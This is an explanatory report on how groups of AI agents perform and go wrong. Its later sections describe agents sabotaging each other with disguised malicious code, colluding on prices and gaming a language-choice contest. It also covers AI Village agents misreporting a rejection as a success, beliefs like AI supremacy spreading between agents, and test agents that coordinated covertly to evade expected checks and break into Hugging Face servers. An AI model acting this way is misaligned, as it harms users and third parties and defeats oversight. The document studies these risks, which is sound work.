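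If the groups did use more computation, their losses in Minecraft are even more striking, because the extra computation did not prevent them. The gain in financial analysis would then be less certain, because a single agent with 45 steps would have had time to follow more leads and might have closed part of the gap.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb: once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make things worse. It comes from an equation that they fitted to all 260 configurations. Leaving out the other terms, the effect of group size is

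0.040A − 0.236PA,

where A rises with the number of agents and P is the single agent's success rate, both in standard deviations from their averages. More agents help as long as 0.040 − 0.236P is positive, which means up to P = 0.17. Converted back, that is a success rate of about 45%. Above it, a single agent leaves too few failures for a group to fix, and the cost of coordination outweighs the gain.

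On the two benchmarks added later, the rule held for about 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but it has clear exceptions. Decentralised groups did better than a single agent on the office tasks, even though the single agent already completed 62.9% of them. On command-line jobs, centralised groups did much worse than a single agent, even though the single agent was well below the threshold.

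The statistics are also weaker than the paper suggests. The estimate of 0.040 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would put the turning point anywhere from −0.31 to 0.66, rather than at 0.17. When the researchers allowed for similarities between results on the same benchmark, the −0.236 term was no longer statistically significant (p rose from 0.004 to 0.105). They still call the threshold their most robust finding because a different term was significant in that test, but that term mostly reflects that groups tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents.

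A small check used three newer models and 100 web questions. A single GPT-5.2 agent got 45% right, Gemini 3.0 Pro 36% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 34%, while the best group for each model scored 48%, 50% and 48% respectively. As the rule predicts, the model with the best single agent gained least, though its gain was only three questions. The full equation had identified the best layout for 87% of the configurations that the researchers held back from the original data, but for all three new models it picked the hybrid layout, which was never the best.

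### What the factor of 17.2 measures

In the study, independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) cite these factors in *SPD-RAG* as a reason for giving their system a coordinator.

The factors are estimates, based on the text that agents produced during a run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They cannot refer to wrong answers, because a single agent failed 53% of tasks on average, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%. Independent groups failed 63%, about 1.2 times as many, and Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at 1.1 to 1.3 times. By itself, the measure of extra work did not predict success once the researchers had accounted for the other differences between groups.

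An orchestrator seems to catch some mistakes. Single agents failed to use a fact they had already established in roughly 16–25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised groups. Adding more communication channels brought new problems, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred in 12.4% of cases in hybrid groups and 1.8% in centralised ones.

The independent groups also had a handicap that real systems can avoid. The software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so it did not pick out the successful attempts. With a reliable check, such groups could do much better than these results suggest.

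### How many independent opinions is a team worth?

Coordination increases faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns with 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. Their formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, but the groups they studied had at most nine agents, and most had three.

Larger teams can also run out of new ideas. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this in teams of up to 30. They named the effect after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who reported in 1913 that people pulled less hard on a rope, per person, as more joined in. Their law is

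R(N) = N_eff / N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

The symbols mean the following:

- N is the number of agents in the team;
- N_eff is the number of independent agents the team is worth;
- R(N) is the share of the team that contributes something independent;
- c sets how strongly the agents' answers are correlated;
- β sets how fast that correlation falls as the team grows.

This is the formula for correlated members with the fixed correlation r replaced by cN^(−β). If β is 0, a team of any size is worth at most 1/c agents. If β is between 0 and 1, the team's worth keeps growing with its size, but more and more slowly.

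Bertalanič and Fortuna measured N_eff by how varied the agents' answers were. If all 30 agents give the same answer, N_eff is 1, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is 2. In the main experiment, copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered each question alone and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, agents saw their teammates' answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own earlier answer, laid out as though a teammate had written it.

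For debates about difficult arithmetic problems, the fitted values were c = 0.57 and β = 0.014. With 30 agents, N^(−β) is about 0.95, so the correlation between two agents is 0.57 × 0.95, or about 0.54. The team is then worth

N_eff = 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8

agents, and the measured value was 1.79. For a team of five, the same law gives about 1.5. The other 25 agents therefore add about a quarter of an independent opinion. Under self-correction (c = 0.34, β = 0.252), the law gives 5.8 for a team of 30, and the measured value was 6.1.

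Most of this extra variety was of little use, because different wrong answers also count as variety. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked instead at whether agents were right or wrong on the same problems, even self-correcting teams of any size were worth no more than about 1.4 independent agents, and debating teams no more than about 1.1.

Before any revision, teams of 30 agents solved about 10% of the arithmetic problems by majority vote. Self-correction raised this to 28.2% and debate to 26.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents apparently benefited from reconsidering the problem, but seeing their teammates' answers added no measurable benefit, although many studies credit such gains to discussion. Debate also required at least ten times as much input text for each agent the team was effectively worth.

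Agents in a debate learned from each other. In teams of ten, changes from a wrong answer to the right one outnumbered the reverse by about 18 to 1. But when most of the team starts out wrong, the others tend to join the majority. No voting rule can correct a unanimous wrong answer, and on graduate-level science questions, debating teams of 30 were unanimous and wrong 48% of the time, compared with 35% for self-correcting teams.

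Mixing models helped somewhat. A team with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents was equivalent to 2.25 independent agents on the arithmetic problems, up from 1.79. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, however, centralised groups that mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below groups using only the stronger model, while decentralised groups gained 2 points. Mixing models therefore helps only if the added models are good enough.

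The law is useful because a small trial can make a large one unnecessary. Values fitted to teams of up to five predicted the worth of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5–12%. But Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly tested small models on questions with one short answer, and the agents had no tools or separate roles. A group can still gain so much in financial analysis because its agents read different company filings instead of voting on the same question. The measure can also be misleading for strong models, because if all 30 agents are right, their answers are identical and N_eff is 1.

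### Forty-five agents searching for security flaws

Searching for flaws in software should suit a group, since there are many places to look and missing a bug in one file does not hold up work on another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such a search in 15 open-source projects. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview the same instructions, separate virtual machines and a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether a reported flaw was real and new.

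For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked separately, each on a part of the code that it had been assigned.

| | Coordinating swarm | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The swarm found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents, but the two did not search the same areas. The separate agents were told to search only the core directories of each project, while the swarm could look anywhere and made about half of its finds outside the core. The roughly 133 flaws it found in the core amount to 4.9 per million tokens, even if all 27 million tokens are counted, which is still about one and a half times the separate agents' rate. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable, which is reasonable because the separate agents found only 21 flaws, and that count could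 easily have been four or five higher or lower by chance.

Much of the swarm's advantage therefore came from choosing where to look. Anthropic could have given separate agents the same freedom, but did not test this. The swarm's agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped, but this comparison cannot show how much. The choice of model also mattered. A swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws.

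Anthropic concludes that the methods complement each other because only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. But the separate agents found just 21 flaws, so the swarm rediscovered more than half of them. It missed the other nine despite using four times as many tokens.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way: they mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws on the other list, or 57%. If its 133 finds were also 57% of all flaws in the core, the total would be about 233. The two searches together found about 142, which would leave around 90. The real number is probably higher, because easy flaws are more likely to turn up in both searches.

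### Building a game together

Agents building one piece of software depend on each other much more. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. One version of the instructions only required the agents to form teams, another specified teams such as programmers and play testers, and a third made one agent the chief executive. The choice of instructions made little difference.

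All the games were bad. They ran at speeds that did not suit people, and their controls were baffling. But the five models differed in how they worked together. Anthropic measured this by the share of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, that made it into the game, and by how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

| Model | Changes accepted | Work on shared files |
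|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Agents worked on the same files, and their changes often clashed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Little, because agents kept to their own files |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In swarms of 80, the agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, most of which the swarm never accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by not collaborating. That works for separate features, but a game also needs its parts to fit together. In an early version of the test, 18 of 30 identical agents that started at the same moment gave their code branches the same name, so copies of one model can interfere with each other even before they communicate.

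Sonnet 5's results suggest that newer models can share work with fewer clashes. However, agents can coordinate well enough to merge their changes and still build poor games, and Sonnet 5's games were also poor. Anthropic did not report what a single agent would have built with the same computation. The test therefore compares ways of working in a group but does not show whether building a game requires one.

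### When each agent knows something different

A group has an advantage when no member has all the facts. Anthropic tested whether agents can use this advantage by giving them "hidden profile" tasks, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced for groups of people in 1985. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four share favour the wrong candidate. Each agent also has facts the others lack, and together these show that the other candidate is better. The agents discuss the choice and then vote.

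Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of other Claude models did so only 17–36% of the time, less often than if each group had flipped a single coin, which would be right half the time. If all four agents in a group voted at random, the better option would win a majority only 31% of the time, because many votes would be tied. Single agents that had all the facts were right nearly every time.

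The groups therefore failed either because an agent did not mention information that only it had, or because the others gave that information too little weight once they had begun to agree, and not because the decision was hard. Research on human groups has found the same pattern.

The near-perfect single agent had all the information, which may not be possible in practice. If four companies each hold confidential information about a supplier, no agent will see all of it. One company's agent would have to decide mostly on the shared facts, which point to the wrong choice. A Mythos 5 group does much better than that agent, though it loses about 15 percentage points through communication compared with an agent that knows everything. Such a loss is consistent with Tran and Kiela's argument.

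Akay and colleagues measured a similar loss when they divided documents among agents, even though one model could read them all. They asked 102 questions about collections of financial reports or academic papers, with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens in each collection. One model that read a whole collection scored 68.0 out of 100. A group with one subagent per document scored 58.1 but cost 38% as much, partly because the subagents ran on a cheaper model. A company with thousands of routine questions might reasonably accept the lower score to save money.

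The group also beat a single agent that searched the collection for relevant passages instead of reading everything. That agent scored 32.8, but the comparison favored the group. The single agent was limited to 10 rounds of searching for the entire collection, while each subagent had up to 5 for its own document. With 11 documents, about the benchmark's average, the group had up to 55 rounds.

### The AI Village

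The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, gives some idea of what happens when agents work side by side for months, which none of these experiments shows. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village began with four agents that ran for two hours a day and has grown to 27 that run for eight. They come from several developers, and each has its own virtual computer and memory file. They communicate by group chat, email and shared documents, and work for one to three weeks at a time on goals such as opening online shops or reducing global poverty.

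Memory is a constant problem. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to record, and when its file grows too long, it replaces the file with a summary. Agents tend to preserve their conclusions better than their doubts about them. An agent that half-checked a document may later find a note saying it checked the document thoroughly. Other agents in the group then build on the mistake. The agents write guides and lists of lessons learned but rarely consult them, so they rediscover the same things. Giving them a way to search the Village's history did not solve this.

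Discussion can also make a task grow. When the agents gained access to a tool for asking people to do things in the physical world, one suggested a work of art visible from space. Another proposed a scavenger hunt, which was far more realistic. Within five minutes, they had added time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a schedule across 24 time zones, praising each other's ideas as they went. Each addition made some sense given the previous one, but nobody was in charge of limiting the hunt's size, and the project collapsed because it had grown too large.

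A campaign against poverty went wrong more gradually. The agents built a website that checks which benefits a person can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably an automated one, which the agents recorded as evidence that their tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. As agents pass summaries to one another, they can come to report a refusal as a success, and a benchmark that ends after one task would not detect this.

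An observer selected these examples, so they cannot show how often such things happen. The Village also has no lone agent with the same goals and computation to compare the group against. Such an agent would probably have some of the same problems, since it would also have to summarise its memories and decide when a vague task is finished. But it would have no teammates to praise its ideas, as agents in the Village did when they called a 24-time-zone scavenger hunt "brilliant".

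## Experiments on how groups of agents go wrong

In experiments, groups of agents have overloaded a shared service, fixed prices, sabotaged each other's work and written less ethical business plans than a single copy of the same model would have. The harm came from how the agents affected one another, so testing each one alone would probably have missed it. But the results vary widely between models, and a short warning almost entirely stopped one of the problems.

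### Similar choices and a flooded queue

Most of the agents in the game-building test gave their code branches the same name, which was more a nuisance than a danger. Anthropic saw the same lack of variety where agents had far more freedom. In a fiction workshop, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Agents in another group were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which computes images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects failed in similar ways, even though they could talk to one another.

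Making the same choice does more harm when agents share something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. At 30 requests a second, a single agent would need about 22 hours to send that many, but 30 agents could do it in 45 minutes.

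Sending requests more often helps an agent only until the others do the same. The incentives may therefore have mattered as much as the identical models, so a group of quite different agents might also have flooded the queue. A limit on requests per agent would help in either case. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

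Communication alone did not stop agents from betraying each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment. Similar herding could do more damage in an electricity market. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works out a scenario in which trading agents herd in such a market.

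### Sellers that stop competing

If several shops sell the same product, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others, which pushes the price down towards cost. Economists call the simplest version of this a Bertrand game. Anthropic had three to eight agents play it, each paying a wholesale price of 10 and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

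A little arithmetic shows why sellers may not need to talk. Suppose n sellers share a monthly profit of 1 at the high price, so each earns 1/n. A seller that undercuts the rest takes the whole 1 for one month, after which the others cut their prices too and nobody earns anything. If a seller values next month's profit at δ times this month's, keeping the high price is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) in total. That is at least 1 when

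δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three sellers need a δ of at least 0.67, and eight need at least 0.875. Patient sellers can therefore keep prices high without an agreement, but this gets harder as the number of sellers grows.

Other experiments partly support this. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two patient language-model agents set prices 22% above the competitive benchmark, three set them 36% above, four 11% and five only 3%. The rise from two agents to three does not fit the simple theory. Giving two agents different information cut the 22% to 7%. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning program prevented lasting collusion, because the older program could not interpret the language model's price signals.

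Replacing one language model with another is less effective. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that a mix of language models does not reliably disrupt collusion. Collusion also does not require an advanced model. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a small open model with 7 billion parameters produced it even though prices began near the competitive level.

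Training also affects whether agents collude. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude models formed illegal cartels. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Developers can therefore reduce collusion, but a shop owner may have little reason to ask for this, because an agent that keeps prices high is doing what the owner wants at the customers' expense.

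### Three agents rewrite one program

Agents can also come into conflict when their instructions cannot all be carried out. Anthropic tested this with a situation inspired by behavior in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine they could all access, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, for four hours each time.

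The agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction, whichever model they ran. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. None of the three instructions was harmful, and the conflict required more than one agent.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or nothing was settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," meaning a hidden background program.

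The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some of them, a Mythos agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. In a real company, an hour of sabotage could take a service offline before the agents made peace.

Agents can also end a conflict without consulting their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent responsible for the Rust version looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions, even though the choice of language belonged to the users.

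Agents do not sabotage one another at every opportunity. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents earn energy by doing jobs, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. One agent did this four times across all runs, and the others never did. Ruining a job had no obvious benefit in the simulation, whereas in Anthropic's test each agent's success undid the others' work. The incompatible instructions in Anthropic's test may therefore have mattered more than the opportunity for sabotage.

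### Trusting a source that lies

Agents that work together also have to decide whose information to believe. In another test, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not see. Four scripted "scouts" each reported on part of that world. One of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

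Suppose two honest scouts report that a road takes 20 minutes and a third scout lies and says 50. The average is 30 minutes, which could make a worse road look better. Anthropic compared the agents with two rules, one that averages every report and one that ignores a scout once two others have exposed it. Newer models behaved more like the second rule. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of routing decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

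A real liar could be harder to catch, because it could tell the truth until a lie was most valuable. Making agents suspicious of everyone would not help, because groups in the hidden-profile tests failed when they gave too little weight to a fact that only one member knew. Anthropic points out that people deal with both problems through reputations, courts and peer review, and that agents do not yet have anything equivalent.

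### Organisations less ethical than one agent

Groups can also make worse ethical choices than their members would make alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents running the same model. Ten tasks asked for a consulting proposal on a business problem drawn from a US enforcement case. One was to increase a regional bank's profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had allegedly done through discriminatory loans.

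The other two tasks were to write software that balanced a business goal against harm to people. A news recommender had to attract views, but false articles were more popular. A hospital program had to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

In the consulting organisations, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another. Shen and colleagues told the single agent to simulate such discussions before writing its proposal, so that role-playing alone would not explain a difference between its proposals and the organisations'. A language model then graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, defined as following Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The software's ethics score depended on the share of false articles it recommended or sepsis cases it missed.

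With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. On the grader's scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because they refused more tasks and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. Among proposals that did address the request, they still scored 2.27 points higher. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also scored single agents higher, giving them 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 and organisations 0.38. The grader's gap was somewhat larger, at 0.85 to 0.42.

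Refusals had less effect in an organisation because agents stopped emailing those that refused. If five agents each independently refused half the time, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time. A larger group is therefore more likely to include a member willing to do something unethical, just as it is more likely to include one that can fix a difficult bug.

Splitting up the work had a similar effect. A web-search intern or a cost specialist saw only part of the problem, and managers often left ethical limits out of the instructions for each part. Reviewers did not reliably catch this. In one run, a coding agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although it had written a more balanced method itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that harmful work can also be divided into parts that look harmless, so that checks on single agents miss it.

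A newer model reduced the problem, but not on every task. The table shows how much lower organisations scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, single agents and organisations both scored about 0.21 better with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1, so the gap between them stayed the same. An organisation running Opus 4.5 scored better than a single Opus 4.1 agent but worse than a single Opus 4.5 agent. A company that upgrades its model may therefore get a more ethical group of agents, but one that is still less ethical than its members are individually.

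Shen and colleagues also found a large gap with Claude Sonnet 4, but no general gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's models avoid the problem, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini often could not send emails in the right format. Changing the organisation's structure made little difference across 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents. The researchers chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary office work.

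### Ideas that spread between agents

One badly behaved agent could also influence the rest. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They had a language model write and repeatedly revise messages, keeping those that spread best, so their results show what a deliberate attempt to spread such ideas can achieve.

In the first of two tests, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One agent, which could only send messages, had secret instructions to spread a belief. The belief could be harmless, such as a love of whales, or worrying, such as the view that AI should dominate people. After 30 turns, a grader read the other agents' saved notes and counted an agent as infected only if its notes clearly promoted the belief.

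Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted it often discussed converting or "purging" the others, though truly harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, they probed the cloud system they ran on. Few beliefs spread when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest.

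The second test was closer to a large network. Two agents met briefly, and each then forgot the conversation except for what it had saved in files. An infected agent then met a new one, and this repeated for up to ten steps. If an infected agent passes the idea on in a share p of meetings, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each meets more than 1/p uninfected ones. For messages that asked agents to carry out a specific action, p was about 50% after the first step, so the threshold would be roughly two meetings.

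However, adding one paragraph to the agents' instructions that warned them about self-spreading ideas made them almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that could get past the warning. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. Giving agents a job to do also limited the spread, mostly because infected agents got distracted and forgot to pass the message on.

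Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a simulated social network for agents, where their method failed to produce a message that spread well by persuasion alone. On Moltbook, a real network for agents, they found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence of great success. They call the risk "real but currently limited", and the Cooperative AI Foundation interprets their results as showing that it is easy to mitigate at present. The evidence supports the Foundation's interpretation for ideas that arrive in messages, as long as somebody adds the warning.

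*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a simple instruction can make agents resistant to others' beliefs. It is better to add the instruction early, because a belief is harder to remove once a group has accepted it. More general reminders may not work. In the three-player games of *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents drifted towards antisocial behavior, and repeating their original instructions often made this worse.

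Ideas that reach an agent through stored memory may be harder to stop. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how agents with harmful goals left notes for later agents. The goals could survive 100 unrelated work sessions. Having a Claude Opus model check the notes reduced transmission from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory reduced it to 11% rather than zero, because agents used ordinary files instead.

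### A bias that no message mentions

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether a bias could spread between agents without anyone noticing it in their messages. The test relies on the fact that mentioning a certain number can make a language model more likely to name a certain animal. The researchers told the first of six agents to favour such a number and talk about it. Each agent then wrote a message to the next. Afterwards, the researchers asked all six for their favourite animal.

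For lions, the effect weakened along the chain but did not disappear. On average, the first agent was about 20 times as likely to name a lion with numbers linked to lions as with random numbers, and the sixth agent was about twice as likely. The comparison with random numbers matters because discussing any number changed the agents' answers. For the sixth agent, the effect was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal by name, so a filter looking for the word would have found nothing in the rest.

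The hidden bias had very little effect on truthfulness. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers linked to false answers with numbers linked to true ones. Accuracy on a quiz about common misconceptions differed by 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Even with the better set of numbers, the third agent got 74.2% right, compared with 78.7% for the same model under neutral instructions and without the conversation. The conversation therefore appears to have reduced the third agent's accuracy about ten times as much as the hidden bias did.

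The subtitle of *Thought Virus* at the machine-learning conference ICML is "Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems", which suits the size of the effect better than the earlier subtitle's phrase "Viral Misalignment". The experiments used two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The link between a number and an animal is specific to each model, so a different model in the chain might repeat the number without picking up the bias. Even so, the Cooperative AI Foundation considers this kind of spread much harder to filter than openly stated ideas.

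### Identical models, short runs and artificial tasks

Most of these experiments used copies of one model with nearly the same instructions. Anthropic expects more varied behavior in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different developers, so its tests may overstate how often agents all make the same choice. But mixing models seems to help less than hoped. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested mixed groups on coding, hiring and peer review and found that models from different families had the same blind spots.

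Better models could make agents' errors more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. Strong models may be converging on the same assumptions. If so, a bank that buys models from three suppliers may get less protection from shared errors than it expects, though real markets have many features that the simulation left out.

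More capable models do not always follow the crowd more closely. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tested how 13 models responded when they could see what others recommended. Models that do not reason before answering strayed 2.4 to 3.2 times as far from their independent judgment as reasoning models did. Both groups strayed further than people did in a 2006 experiment on music downloads, but the comparison is rough because the materials and tasks differed.

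Short runs can overstate or understate how badly groups of agents go wrong. In the fight over the program, no person stepped in for four hours. In many offices, somebody would notice that the program had switched languages twice and tell the agents to stop. But thirty turns give an idea little time to take hold. Agents in the AI Village took much longer than that to turn a polite rejection into a claim of success. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not generally examine very long working histories, which could make spread easier or harder.

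Artificial tasks have similar problems. Agents with no job or defined role were the easiest to infect, but many real agents have a job and a defined role. Real agents may also have access to payments, customer records or robots, so the same behavior could do more damage. The researchers usually chose situations in which trouble was likely, because a test that gives agents no reason to fight reveals little about conflict. The rates they measured therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a company's agents would collude or sabotage each other in ordinary work.

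## Incidents in which AI agents acted together

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents and had meant each to work alone. Nobody had told them to cooperate or to attack a real company. Agents also acted together in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, where some used accounts that others had created. Copies of Anthropic's Claude also worked together in an espionage campaign, in which human hackers divided the work among them.

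### An impossible test and a message board

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 hacking tasks. Each task names a flaw in a piece of software, and the agent has to use that flaw to get a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI writes in its technical report of August 2026 that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model. Many of these were probably impossible, because the named flaw could not be used to get the flag.

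OpenAI had weakened the safeguards to measure what the models could do. It switched off the filters that its public products use to block dangerous hacking requests. It also disclosed in July that the models ran with "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they turned down fewer hacking tasks. General security monitoring kept running and raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so the Cooperative AI Foundation is only partly right that the company disabled its monitoring systems. Staff traced the June alert to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board and decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several warnings.

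The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to communicate, but they all installed software from the same internal store. In May, an agent in training left a note there asking others for a missing file, and more notes followed. Heavy use by agents later crashed the store, and OpenAI replaced it on 6 July, which erased the messages. Two days later, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could create folders in the new store and that other agents could see the folders' names. It created a folder whose name was a request for help.

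Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research. They found that more than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

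The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the named flaw. Submitting the flag would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's version of the test had no second check on how the agents had obtained it. But some agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that there would be such a check. Much of what the agents did over the next few days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an effort to get past the check they expected.

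### From the board to the break-in

On 9 July, an agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger computing budget, took over the founder's notes and became the main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

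The agents also made rules that let them put an action on hold, veto another agent's plan or claim ownership of a shared resource. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents adopted digital signatures and signed 429 messages on a single day. But the rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody answered.

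On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents discovered flaws that let them read files on the company's servers and then run their own programs there. Hundreds dropped other projects to help. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

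The agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Within 13 hours of first running their own code, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also took over a third party's cloud workspace and used a stranger's account on another service to store files. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

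Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, the day a security alert led the company to start shutting the tests down.

### What the group added

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that pooling work and computing power took the agents well beyond what one of them might achieve alone. Hundreds of agents also had far more computation than one, so this is not yet evidence of aggregated capability. Wijk and colleagues make the stronger claim that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the same results.

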